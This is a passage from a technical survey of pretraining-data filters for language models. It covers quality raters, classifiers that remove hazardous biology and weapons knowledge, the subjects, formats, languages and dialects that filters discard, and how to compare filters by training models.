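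Raters also seem to agree more about topic than about quality. Essential AI measured how well its Qwen rater agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a variant of Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. On random pages, kappa was 0.81 for subjects at the level of "mathematics" and 0.52 for technical correctness. All three are language models, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice.

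For code, filtering by programming language is a poor substitute for filtering by content. In an experiment with single training steps, Xing and colleagues found that Python samples were, on average, the least helpful of ten languages for a set of short Python exercises. The effects of the Python samples also varied the most, so they probably included some of the most useful files and some of the most harmful. A filter that selects files only because they are in Python would keep both.

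A stricter topic filter doesn't guarantee a better model. Essential AI took pages labelled as mathematics, ranked them with the FineMath classifier and kept about as many tokens as FineMath has. A model trained on these pages solved 22.4% of a set of school word problems, while one trained on FineMath solved 26.4%. The difference may be due to FineMath's text extraction, which preserves formulas, but its physics pages may also have helped.

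Removing menus from pages before scoring them prevents some mistakes with little loss of quality. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had a language model clean each page first. Models trained on text cleaned by a 14-billion-parameter model did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on text cleaned by a 671-billion-parameter one.

A stronger rater should reread documents near the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scores documents from 0 to 1, and they tried two thresholds on the 89 million documents for the last stage of training. The filter removed 4.96% of the documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5, so about 2.6 million documents lay between the two. If these are of average length, a 70-billion-parameter rater could read them in about 140 hours on one H100, plus the time to process its instructions. The second prompt should use a different question, such as which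 passage explains the subject, because the rater would mostly repeat the old mistakes if given the old question. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a related check for a mathematics model, in which a language model gave a verdict, with written reasons, on random documents from each source.

### Filters that remove hazardous knowledge

Low precision matters much less when a developer wants to remove a rare subject than when they want to collect it. Suppose that the 1,000 documents in the first example are hazardous, and the developer uses the same filter to remove them. It flags 20,800 documents, of which 19,980 are harmless, but removing these loses only 2% of the harmless text. The 180 hazardous documents that the filter misses are the serious mistakes, because the model will train on them. The developer therefore works hardest to raise $r$, rather than to reduce $f$ as they would when collecting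 a subject.

O'Brien and colleagues followed this reasoning and chose to remove too much. They started their labelled data with 24,453 papers on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications, and 66,360 on other biology. Papers look very different from web pages, so the team had a model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. When they used Llama 3.3 70B to label web documents, they instructed it to flag borderline cases and to lean towards flagging technical text about Covid.

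The keyword search had a recall of 98% on the test documents. Its precision was 58% without Llama-labelled web documents in the test set and 44% with them. Given the group sizes, it must have flagged 53% and 69% of the harmless documents, respectively. On the real pretraining data, it flagged only 8.4% of all documents, because most web pages don't resemble biology papers, so the test precision doesn't apply to the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision there, but they think the filters probably flag many harmless documents. With the classifier as a second stage and a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If those were exactly the hazardous ones, the keyword search's precision on the corpus was about 11%.

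The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them with questions about dual-use biology. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The team left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

| Filter | Dual-use biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 44.9% |
| Keyword search throughout | 35.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword search, with the classifier added for the last stage | 34.0% | 44.8% |

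Even the crude filter lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points. Adding the classifier recovered nearly all of that loss without improving the model's score on the hazardous questions. The full two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers on documents that Claude had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harm, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the smaller model. Filtering with it reduced accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would again score 25%,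 and caused no significant drop on the other tests.

Adding Sonnet as a second step made the result worse, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may not capture the definition of harm well enough. Anyone adding a rater to a first pass that takes little compute should test the combination on real documents. The team also read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the target, but this check doesn't measure how many hazardous documents the filter missed.

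Companies publish little about how they filter training data for their own products. OpenAI has said that it filtered the training data of its 2025 open-weights model for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In Fortune (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, calls such companies "incredibly secretive" about their methods.

The harmless documents that these filters remove, 2% of the corpus, tend to be about neighbouring subjects rather than being a random sample. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. Anthropic has since warned that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

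Rathi and Radford reduced this damage by filtering tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They labelled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. A token counted as medical if at least two medical features responded strongly to it, and the label could spread to adjacent tokens. They then trained a classifier of 224 million parameters on these labels. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, while a similar classifier that labelled whole documents scored 0.941 on that task.

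The token filter still worked better. For the same loss of medical ability, it did less harm to the model's ability in biology. At Rathi and Radford's largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to do as well as the document-filtered one. They also found that a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the developer lowers the threshold to flag more text and trains with enough computation.

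It is unclear how much harm a few missed documents do. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of dangerous biology. But *DETER* (2026) reports that only 100,000 tokens of medical text, about 75,000 words, were enough for its largest filtered model to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also found that filtering was fairly easy to reverse. If so little text can restore the knowledge, missed documents could matter, although they probably teach a model less when scattered among billions of others than when it trains on them alone.

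Using the same classifier to filter the data and to choose the test documents can hide these misses. *DETER* acknowledges this risk in its own experiments, where one classifier did both. If the classifier mistakes a type of medical page for ordinary text, the model trains on those pages and the medical test leaves them out. The developer therefore also needs test documents chosen without the classifier.

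## Useful documents that are thrown away

A wrongly discarded document is less likely to be noticed than one that was wrongly kept, because someone may come across the kept one in the corpus, but hardly anyone looks through the discarded documents. For FineWeb-Edu, the discarded set is about ten times the size of the corpus.

Reading a few discarded documents can be falsely reassuring. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 documents are good, and a filter discards 8,800 documents, including 200 of the good ones. Someone who reads 100 of the discarded documents will find about two good ones on average, and has a 10% chance of finding none. The filter will seem to work well even though it discarded a fifth of the good documents.

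A classifier can have high accuracy even if it misses every good document. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three fastText classifiers for Arabic web text. Two of them had high accuracy on a sample of web pages but didn't correctly identify any high-quality texts. The team then tested all three on 52 texts, half of them good. A balanced test like this reveals when a classifier rejects everything, but with only 26 good texts it can measure recall only to within about 20 percentage points.

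Benchmarks reveal a loss only if they test what the filter removed, and even then an average can hide it. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on Dolma, a mostly web-based corpus that is 13% code. They scored the models on 20 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A perplexity filter that discarded half the text raised the average score from 5.8 to 8.2, but the score on tests of symbolic problems, such as algorithms and arithmetic, fell from 13.2 to 7.9.

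### Subjects

Penedo and colleagues checked which subjects FineWeb-Edu favours by comparing 50,000 documents from FineWeb with 50,000 from the filtered version. They grouped the documents by embedding similarity and used Llama 3.1 70B to name the 100 densest groups. The table shows some of the largest changes in a group's share of the corpus.

| Subject group | Change in share (percentage points) |
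|---|---|
| Education, learning, teaching | +3.2 |
| History, culture, politics | +2.2 |
| Health, medicine, biology | +1.8 |
| Food, summer, recipes | −2.1 |
| Places, travel, real estate | −2.5 |
| Entertainment, film, theatre | −2.8 |
| Business, finance, law | −3.2 |

A subject can gain share and still lose most of its documents. If a filter keeps a fraction $f$ of all documents, the fraction it keeps of one subject is

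$$f\times\frac{\text{share after filtering}}{\text{share before filtering}}$$

Suppose the filter keeps 8% of documents, and education and business each make up 4% of the original corpus. If education rises to 7.2% of the kept documents, the filter has still discarded about 86% of the education documents. If business falls to 0.8%, the filter has discarded 98.4% of the business documents.

The team also measured how well the models from their 350-billion-token runs on each corpus predicted text from many sources, using perplexity (lower is better).

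| Text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |
| Tweets in white Americans' English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Common Crawl pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Wikipedia on natural and physical sciences | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |

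Penedo and colleagues conclude that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, the filtered corpus, predicts Wikipedia, academic writing and code better, while one trained on FineWeb predicts broad web text better. Within Wikipedia, the FineWeb-Edu model was better on articles about science, history and religion but worse on sport, mass media and entertainment. Filtering therefore reduced what the model learned about these last three subjects as well as about informal writing. The FineWeb-Edu model was also much worse at predicting tweets, but perplexity on tweets doesn't measure how well a model would answer someone who writes that way.

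Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found a similar pattern in FineWeb-Edu's scores across their 26 subject categories. Science was among the highest-scoring categories, and a threshold of 3 or 4 would clearly over-represent some categories. They don't treat this imbalance as an error in itself, but it becomes one if the model is intended for use in a low-scoring category.

Some subjects may score low partly because of how people write about them. When pages in the books and literature category were rewritten in Wikipedia style, nearly three quarters scored above the median of the originals. A filter may therefore reject a lively book review but keep a dry summary of the same book.

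### Formats

A reference-set classifier can reject good writing whose format differs from that of the classifier's good examples. Seo and colleagues retrained a fastText classifier the way the DCLM team had. Their good examples were explanations from a Reddit forum and a set of instructions with answers, so most were questions and answers. The other examples came from RefinedWeb, an already cleaned web corpus.

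The team found many well-formed texts, particularly ones resembling news articles, among the documents that this classifier gave a 0% chance of being high quality. One listed donations by fashion and cosmetics companies during the Covid pandemic, including $10,000 that one label had set aside for medical supplies. Many documents that scored 100% were nonsense.

Seo and colleagues suggest that news is common on the web but almost absent from sets of questions and answers, so the classifier treats a news style as evidence of low quality. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If the two training sets are the same size, an ideal classifier gives a document of a certain type the score

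$$\frac{c}{c+w}$$

where $c$ is that type's share of the good examples and $w$ its share of the web examples. If news makes up 0.1% of the good examples and 20% of the web examples, a news article scores 0.5%, however well someone wrote it. A format that makes up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web examples scores 95%, even for a poor page.

The team gives no counts, so the share of news that such a filter discards is unknown. They also retrained the classifier instead of testing DCLM's own, and they were promoting a rival method. Still, the mechanism applies to any classifier that learns what "good" means from a narrow set of examples.

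A rater with a written rubric avoids this mistake because it scores web pages directly and can give some news articles high scores. It can still penalise a format if the rubric describes a different one. FineWeb-Edu's rubric mentions textbooks, tutorials and exercises, and several groups of sports pages made up a smaller share of the data after filtering with it, including one that Llama labelled as baseball news.

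### Languages

In many languages, developers have too few good examples to train a classifier. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier trained on some languages could filter another. The paper used reference-set classifiers, with instruction data and exam questions among the good examples and random web pages as the bad ones. The classifiers shared an embedding model that covers about 100 languages, so they could score French without having trained on French text.

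The researchers filtered French pages with several classifiers, kept the top 10% each time, and trained models of a billion parameters on 103 billion tokens.

| Languages used to train the classifier | Average on eight French tests |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 39.5% |
| French | 40.9% |
| Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan | 40.6% |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 41.5% |

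Changing the random seed used to sample a classifier's training data could shift the French average by 0.8 points, so the differences between the three classifiers mean little. A classifier trained on unrelated languages still worked about as well as the French one, which is encouraging for languages with few good examples. Turki and colleagues can't tell whether that classifier recognises quality or only formatting that the good examples share across languages.

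The classifiers disagreed about many individual pages. A page about a Paris park begins with a table of opening hours, then gives local history and describes the plants. The French classifier ranked it about 328 millionth, far below the cut, while the Nordic one ranked it about 8 millionth, well above the cut. The classifier trained on the other Romance languages moved a short report on a sprinter's qualification for a world championship semi-final down by 304 million places. The researchers say that this classifier favours encyclopaedic text over ordinary reporting, so using a classifier trained on other languages can also skew which kinds of text are kept.

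A filter can also discard documents because their language is rare in the pool. Seo and colleagues' filter removes documents whose words are unusually common or unusually rare in the corpus. When they added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter put nearly all of it among the 10% of documents furthest from the norm. Once the Chinese text exceeded 20% of the English, only about 10% of it fell in that group, as would be expected if documents were chosen at random. They defend this on the grounds that a model can't learn a language from so little text. That may be true of the small corpus, but the same documents would be useful to a developer who has more Chinese text elsewhere. Filtering each language separately avoids the problem.

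### Whose writing the filters remove

The early evidence on how filtering affects writers comes from studies of reference-set classifiers. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues studied the scores that the GPT-3 filter gave to high-school newspapers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites their study when it warns that quality filters often exclude whole communities and subjects.

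Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (*AboutMe*, 2024) extended the question to 10.3 million websites. They used each site's "about" page to identify the site's subject, location and, for personal sites, the owner's occupation. They then ran ten filters on a different page from each site. Four were reference-set classifiers, four identified English text, one measured perplexity and one applied DeepMind's Gopher rules.

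For most of the filters, the study recorded which pages would be kept if a developer took only the top-scoring 10%, and which would be lost if the developer removed only the bottom 10%. A filter with no preference would put 10% of each group's pages in the top tenth and 10% in the bottom tenth. A classifier trained with Reddit-linked pages as its good examples put 43% of game developers' pages in the top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. One trained on Wikipedia favoured pages by sopranos and composers over those by wedding planners. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

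Subject explained more of the quality scores than region did. Individuals did better than organisations with every filter, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. The tools for identifying English produced the largest regional differences. One of these tools was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with another language.

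None of those filters used a rater. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 newer filters on African American Language, the varieties of English that many African Americans speak. The filters included classifiers, perplexity models and language models that rate documents. Each filter scored equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the mainstream English of white Americans. Thirteen gave higher average scores to the mainstream texts. Two of the other three were classifiers with Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so at most one rating model was an exception. A lower average doesn't show how many texts a filter would remove, because that depends on the threshold.

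Deas and colleagues also counted such documents in published corpora. These documents made up 0.03% of a FineWeb sample and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of their share in FineWeb. If FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps around 8% of all pages, it keeps roughly one in 400 of these documents.

These counts are rough, because the tool that found the documents was built for tweets. When three speakers of African American Language checked a sample from C4, they found features of the language in only 23% of even the texts about which the tool was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a filter should remove, so the thirtyfold drop could overstate the loss of real writing. The perplexity results for tweets, which don't depend on counts of web documents, also suggest a loss. FineWeb's model had 2.5 times as high a perplexity on tweets in African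 American English as on tweets in white Americans' English, and the ratio rose to 3 with FineWeb-Edu.

### The case for a selective filter

Some of these losses are what the developer asked for. Penedo and colleagues wanted pages suited to school teaching, so a shortage of hotel listings is expected. Training on FineWeb-Edu also made the model worse at predicting text from 4chan and several misogynist forums, which few developers would object to.

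Keeping more of a group's writing doesn't always serve that group. The annotators in *Data Caricatures* judged 29% of the African American Language texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to produce, and 25% likely to reinforce stereotypes, though they often disagreed on both questions. They also thought about half of the texts were unlikely to have been written by speakers of the language. Some came from companies imitating the language in marketing. Lucy and colleagues note that some writers would prefer to stay out of training data.

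Rejected text is also worse for training on average. *From Data to Device* reports that when the developers of the German model ELMOD trained models on data of different quality, the one trained on rejected data did worst on German tasks. This is good evidence for filtering, but it can't show that every rejected document should have been rejected, because a model trained on the rejected data would still be poor if one page in 40 were excellent.

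The best defence of strict filtering is that a developer can combine the filtered corpus with others. The documentation for FineWeb recommends adding code datasets and specialised sources such as Wikipedia, and *SmolLM2* made up for most of FineWeb-Edu's weakness on everyday scenes by mixing in DCLM. This works if the lost material exists somewhere else. Code and encyclopaedias are easy to find, but a repair thread from an obscure forum may exist only among the discarded documents. Everyday African American speech is also hard to find. Most of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of it over tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

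### Recovering what the filter loses

A developer first has to know which kinds of document the filter removes. Negoiță and colleagues labelled Romanian texts by topic, format and level of education, from preschool to postgraduate, as well as giving them an educational score. With such labels, a developer can calculate the share of recipes, news reports or university-level pages that passes each threshold. A group that loses 98% of its pages is worth checking, even if the overall figures look fine.

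One remedy is a separate threshold for each subject or language. In an invented example, a developer wants about 53,000 pages from a pool of a million.

| Subject | Pages in pool | Kept with one threshold | Kept with the top 5.3% of each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 100,000 | 30,000 | 5,300 |
| Business | 500,000 | 15,000 | 26,500 |
| Travel | 400,000 | 8,000 | 21,200 |

Separate thresholds restore the original balance, but they replace 24,700 science pages with business and travel pages that scored lower. This is an improvement if the rubric underrates good travel writing, but if most travel pages are hotel advertisements, it adds more of them to the corpus. A compromise, such as keeping the top 15% of science and the top 4% of the others, limits the loss in either case.

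The best evidence for separate thresholds comes from comparing languages. Using a classifier trained on many languages, Turki and colleagues raised the average French score from 40.6% to 42.1% by keeping 15% of pages instead of 10%. This gain of 1.5 points is larger than the 0.8 points that a change of random seed can cause. The same change in Spanish added only 0.4 points.

Keeping 56% of the Arabic text gave an average of 37.6%, compared with 37.1% for keeping 20% and 37.0% for 10%. The stricter Arabic versions had so little text that the team repeated it five and ten times, so the result reflects both stricter filtering and repetition. A developer working in a language with little text would face both effects anyway.

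The evidence about subjects is less direct. Marin's separate cut-offs for code, prose and mathematics are a sensible precaution, but the pipeline's results don't isolate their effect because the cut-offs are only one part of it.

Another remedy is to keep a document if any of several classifiers scores it highly, which would have saved the page about the Paris park. Suppose 10% of documents are good, and each of two classifiers accepts 60% of the good documents and 2% of the others. If their errors are independent, keeping every document that either classifier accepts raises recall from 60% to 84% and lowers precision from 77% to 70%.

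Combining classifiers helps less if they share the same preferences, because they then miss the same documents, so a second classifier should have a different rubric or different examples of good documents. The strongest evidence for combining classifiers is Nemotron-CC, which used three and kept about three times as much text as FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone without lowering the benchmark average. The combination also lets in whatever each classifier overrates, such as the nonsense that Seo and colleagues found at the top of their ranking, so it needs a basic check for meaningless text.

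A developer can also change the text used to define what is normal. Seo and colleagues calculated their word frequencies from an equal mix of Dolma and GitHub code, then filtered Dolma again. The score on symbolic problems rose from 11.1 to 12.2, still below the 13.2 for the unfiltered corpus, and the overall average rose from 9.2 to 9.5. But the language understanding score fell from 10.3 to 9.0, so recovering one kind of text may have meant losing some of another. For a filter based on a rater, the nearest equivalent is to add the missing kind of document to the rubric and to the student's training examples.

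Some useful pages fail the filter only because their text is messy. Liang's model, which both cleans and judges a page's text, got far more text than DCLM's method from the same pool. Cleaning may therefore be a better way to recover much of what a strict filter discards than lowering the threshold.

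## Testing a filter by training models on what it keeps

To find out whether a filter's selection is useful, a developer has to train models on it. The developer keeps everything except the filter the same, so any difference between the models comes from the filter or from chance.

### How to run a comparison

The developer applies each filter to the same pool of documents and draws a random selection from that pool as a control. The developer then trains a separate model on each selection, keeping the architecture, settings and number of tokens the same. Each run is repeated with several random seeds, which change the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, and all the models take the same tests, chosen beforehand.

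*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpus, turned this test into a standard procedure at five scales. The second smallest uses a model of 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 28.8 billion tokens chosen from a pool of 1.64 trillion. One run takes 240 hours on an H100, or about $530 at $2.20 an hour. Comparing eight filters with three seeds each would cost about $12,700. A single run with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens costs about $8,100.

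The pool needs to contain many more tokens than the training run uses. In the $530 version, a filter has to keep at least 1.8% of the pool's tokens, or the model will see some text twice. If training repeats text from a strict filter but not from a loose one, as in the Arabic runs by Turki and colleagues, the comparison reflects the effects of repetition as well as selection.

Comparing models trained on equal numbers of tokens also ignores the computation spent on filtering. In *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025), choosing the data took about 15 hours on 384 GPUs, while training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens took about two days. If a developer will use the selection only once, a fairer comparison would give the control another 15 hours of training.

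### How large a difference has to be

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, with three full runs per corpus at a billion parameters. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points on most tests.

If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each filter gets $n$ runs, the difference between two filters' averages has a standard error of

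$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Suppose the scores of models trained on one filter's output have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points between runs. If $\sigma=2$, the difference between two filters' average scores has a standard error of 2.8 points with one run per filter and 1.6 points with three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about $16\sigma^2/d^2$ runs per filter. For a one-point difference, that means 16 runs per filter if $\sigma$ is 1 and four if $\sigma$ is 0.5. Averaging many tests usually reduces $\sigma$, so averages are safer to compare than single tests.

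Few teams have the compute for 16 runs per filter. As a compromise, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* trains ten models on one corpus and assumes that results on the other corpora vary as much. If a filter includes a trained classifier, the developer should also retrain the classifier with new seeds, because randomness in its training can change the result.

A comparison measures only the average effect of a whole selection. If replacing the junk in a corpus would raise the score by 0.3 points, detecting the gain with $\sigma=1$ would take about 180 runs per filter, whereas a person reading a sample might spot the junk in an afternoon.

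Large models can also tolerate a lot of junk. Mohri and colleagues took web documents that weren't in their pool, shuffled the words in each, and added them to the training data. This made a model with 15 million parameters worse at predicting normal text. But a model with 330 million parameters eventually predicted normal text better than one trained on the pool alone, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as pool text. The shuffled documents may have helped because they still showed which words occur together. A filter that keeps many bad documents could therefore do well in a training comparison.

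### FineWeb-Edu and a German test

FineWeb-Edu reports the best-known gains from a rater-based filter, from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. The runs didn't need to repeat data, because each used only about a quarter as many tokens as the filtered corpus holds. Even if single runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the ARC gain would be nearly four standard errors with one run each. The MMLU gain would be only 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own. But that gain matters more than its size suggests, because guessing scores 25% on MMLU and the model's margin over guessing rose by half, from 8 points to 12.

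*From Data to Device*, the paper on the German model ELMOD, adapted FineWeb-Edu's method to German, with a Mistral model as the rater. It tested text kept at several thresholds, along with rejected text, by training models of 2.7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and averaging the results on German versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU.

| Training text | Share of words kept in one crawl | Result |
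|---|---|---|
| Rejected by hand-written document rules | – | Worst |
| Everything that passed the hand-written rules | 100% | Better than the rejected text |
| Score of 1 or more | 48% | No better than everything |
| Score of 2 or more | 17% | Better |
| Score of 3 or more | 4% | No better than 2 or more |

The team chose a threshold of 2 because a threshold of 3 would have discarded three quarters of the remaining text for no gain. The rejected text came from a step before the classifier, which removes documents for reasons such as having too few words or too many bullet points. The poor result therefore supports those rules but doesn't test the classifier. To test the classifier in the same way, the team would have needed to train a model only on pages that scored below 2. These runs were also only a two-hundredth as long as ELMOD's final training, so a difference between thresholds of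 2 and 3 could still appear with longer training.

### A simple classifier against Ask-LLM

The DCLM team compared several kinds of filter on the same pool, which they had already cleaned with hand-written rules. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the documents each filter kept and measured its "core" score, an average over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100.

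| Filter | Core score |
|---|---|
| FastText, with instruction data and Reddit explanations as good examples | 30.2 |
| A language model's confidence in its predictions | 29.2 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 |
| Ask-LLM | 28.6 |
| No further filter | 27.5 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| Removal of documents with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| Most linked-to pages | 26.1 |

Ask-LLM, which uses a rater's probability of answering "yes", beat the control by 1.1 points. The fastText reference-set classifier beat the control by 2.7 points and takes far less computation. On a broader average of 53 tests, Ask-LLM scored 14.3, slightly below the 14.6 scored with no further filter.

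It is hard to say how much of this is chance, because the team acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat a one-point difference in core score between two methods of removing duplicates as within the range of chance. By that standard, the gap between Ask-LLM and perplexity filtering could be chance, and the 1.6-point gap between Ask-LLM and fastText is probably real.

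The winning result also used one particular set of good examples. At 6.9 billion parameters, a model trained on data filtered by the same fastText method scored 41.0 when the good examples were instruction data and Reddit explanations, but only 35.7 when they were Wikipedia. A model trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus built without such a classifier, scored 36.9 at that size. Changing the examples made a bigger difference than switching between fastText and Ask-LLM had at the smaller size.

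Later results show that a student classifier trained on a rater's labels can compete with the best reference-set classifier. In the Nemotron-CC tests, which applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to the same pool, FineWeb-Edu's did slightly better. The DCLM paper reports that a model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM beat one trained on FineWeb-Edu by 48.9 to 41.9 on the core score and by 50.8% to 37.3% on MMLU, but those corpora also differ in text extraction and removal of duplicates.

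*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* got a better model by choosing documents with a combination of three scores (FineWeb-Edu's, DCLM's and similarity to Wikipedia) than by training on FineWeb-Edu. Rater labels transfer between languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained a multilingual version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier on English labels alone and used it to filter 21 languages. Billion-parameter models trained on the top-scoring 10% did significantly better than models trained on data selected without a classifier.

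### Whether human judgment predicts usefulness

The DCLM team also tested whether filters that agree with people produce better models. Sixteen AI researchers, all graduate students or professors, labelled 499 random documents as good or bad, with three people labelling each document. The team asked them to judge how useful a document would be for training a language model, and gave them a link to a list of the tests that would be used to evaluate the model. All three labellers agreed on 281 documents, and pairs agreed 71% of the time on average. If good and bad were equally common, guessing would give 50%.

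For each filter, the team calculated the ROC-AUC, the chance that the filter scores a randomly chosen good document higher than a randomly chosen bad one. They compared this with the core score of a model trained on the documents that filter scored in roughly the top 15%.

| Filter | Agreement with people (ROC-AUC) | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-LLM | about 82% | about 28.5 |
| Best fastText classifiers | about 73% | over 31 |
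| Worst fastText classifier | about 73% | lower |

The filter that agreed best with people was a poor one for training, and the best and worst fastText filters agreed with people equally well. The team found a weak positive relationship between agreement with people and results on StrategyQA, and a negative one on SQuAD. Agreement explained less than 30% of the variation in results on either test. For almost all the other tests, they saw no relationship. They suggest that people may choose documents that are too alike.

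This is good evidence that agreement with people doesn't guarantee a useful filter, but it doesn't show that human judgment is worthless for choosing data, because nobody in the study trained a model on documents that people had chosen. The ROC-AUC covers the whole ranking, while the filter uses only the top 15% (about 75 of the 499 documents), so two filters can agree with people equally well overall and still choose very different documents. The labels were also noisy, and the people were guessing at usefulness instead of applying a clear rubric.

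A student's agreement with its labels can be just as poor a guide to how well a model will do when trained on the documents it selects. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared students that imitated the same ranking of documents. A student with 302 million parameters matched the ranking on 82.4% of held-out documents, while fastText matched it on 75.4%. The model trained on fastText's selection still scored slightly higher, 62.2 against 61.6, so the more accurate student brought no benefit. Human labels and held-out accuracy are still the right way to check whether a filter follows its rubric.

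### Why a reference-set classifier ranks by a ratio

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (revised June 2026), by a researcher at Oxford and colleagues at Apple, examines why reference-set classifiers work, starting with what they learn.

Let $p_H(x)$ be the probability of drawing document $x$ from the good set and $p_L(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the ordinary web. The classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives $x$ a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The usual training loss is $-\log s$ when a document comes from the good set and $-\log(1-s)$ when it comes from the web. For document $x$, the average loss is therefore proportional to

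$$-p_H(x)\log s-p_L(x)\log(1-s)$$

This is smallest where its derivative is zero, so where $p_H(x)/s=p_L(x)/(1-s)$. Solving for $s$ gives the formula behind the low scores for news articles:

$$s(x)=\frac{p_H(x)}{p_H(x)+p_L(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_H(x)}{p_L(x)}$$

The score rises with $r$, so an ideal classifier ranks documents by the ratio of the two probabilities. A document scores high when it is common in the good set and rare on the web. With made-up shares, the ranking might look like this.

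| Type of text | Share of good set | Share of web | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with answers | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| Encyclopaedic articles | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Conversation | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Advertisements and menus | 0% | 47% | 0 |

Keeping the top 53% removes the advertisements and leaves the three types that make up the good set. Keeping the top 3% leaves only questions with answers, so a model trained on that selection gets no examples of the other two types, which make up 70% of the good set and include conversation, its largest part.

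### Better test scores, worse prediction of the good set

The researchers trained models of 350 million parameters on selections from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus large enough that they never had to repeat text. They used several good sets, including instruction data and a collection called KnowledgePile. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose as they kept a smaller share of the corpus. With a good set of mathematical pages, however, the strictest selection did worse, probably because it was too specialised.

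As the filter became stricter, the models usually predicted the good set better at first and then worse. With KnowledgePile and one of the instruction sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the good set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did. This should not have happened if the classifier worked by finding web pages that resemble the good set.

The researchers explain this by saying that the classifier also filters the good set. They split KnowledgePile into ten groups by the classifier's score. As selection became stricter, the trained models got steadily better at predicting the top group and sharply worse at predicting the bottom group. The top group was also closest to the ARC questions. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top group improved its ARC score, but fine-tuning it on the full set didn't. Documents in the good set that look like ordinary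 web text are more likely to be poor, so losing them does little harm to the test scores.

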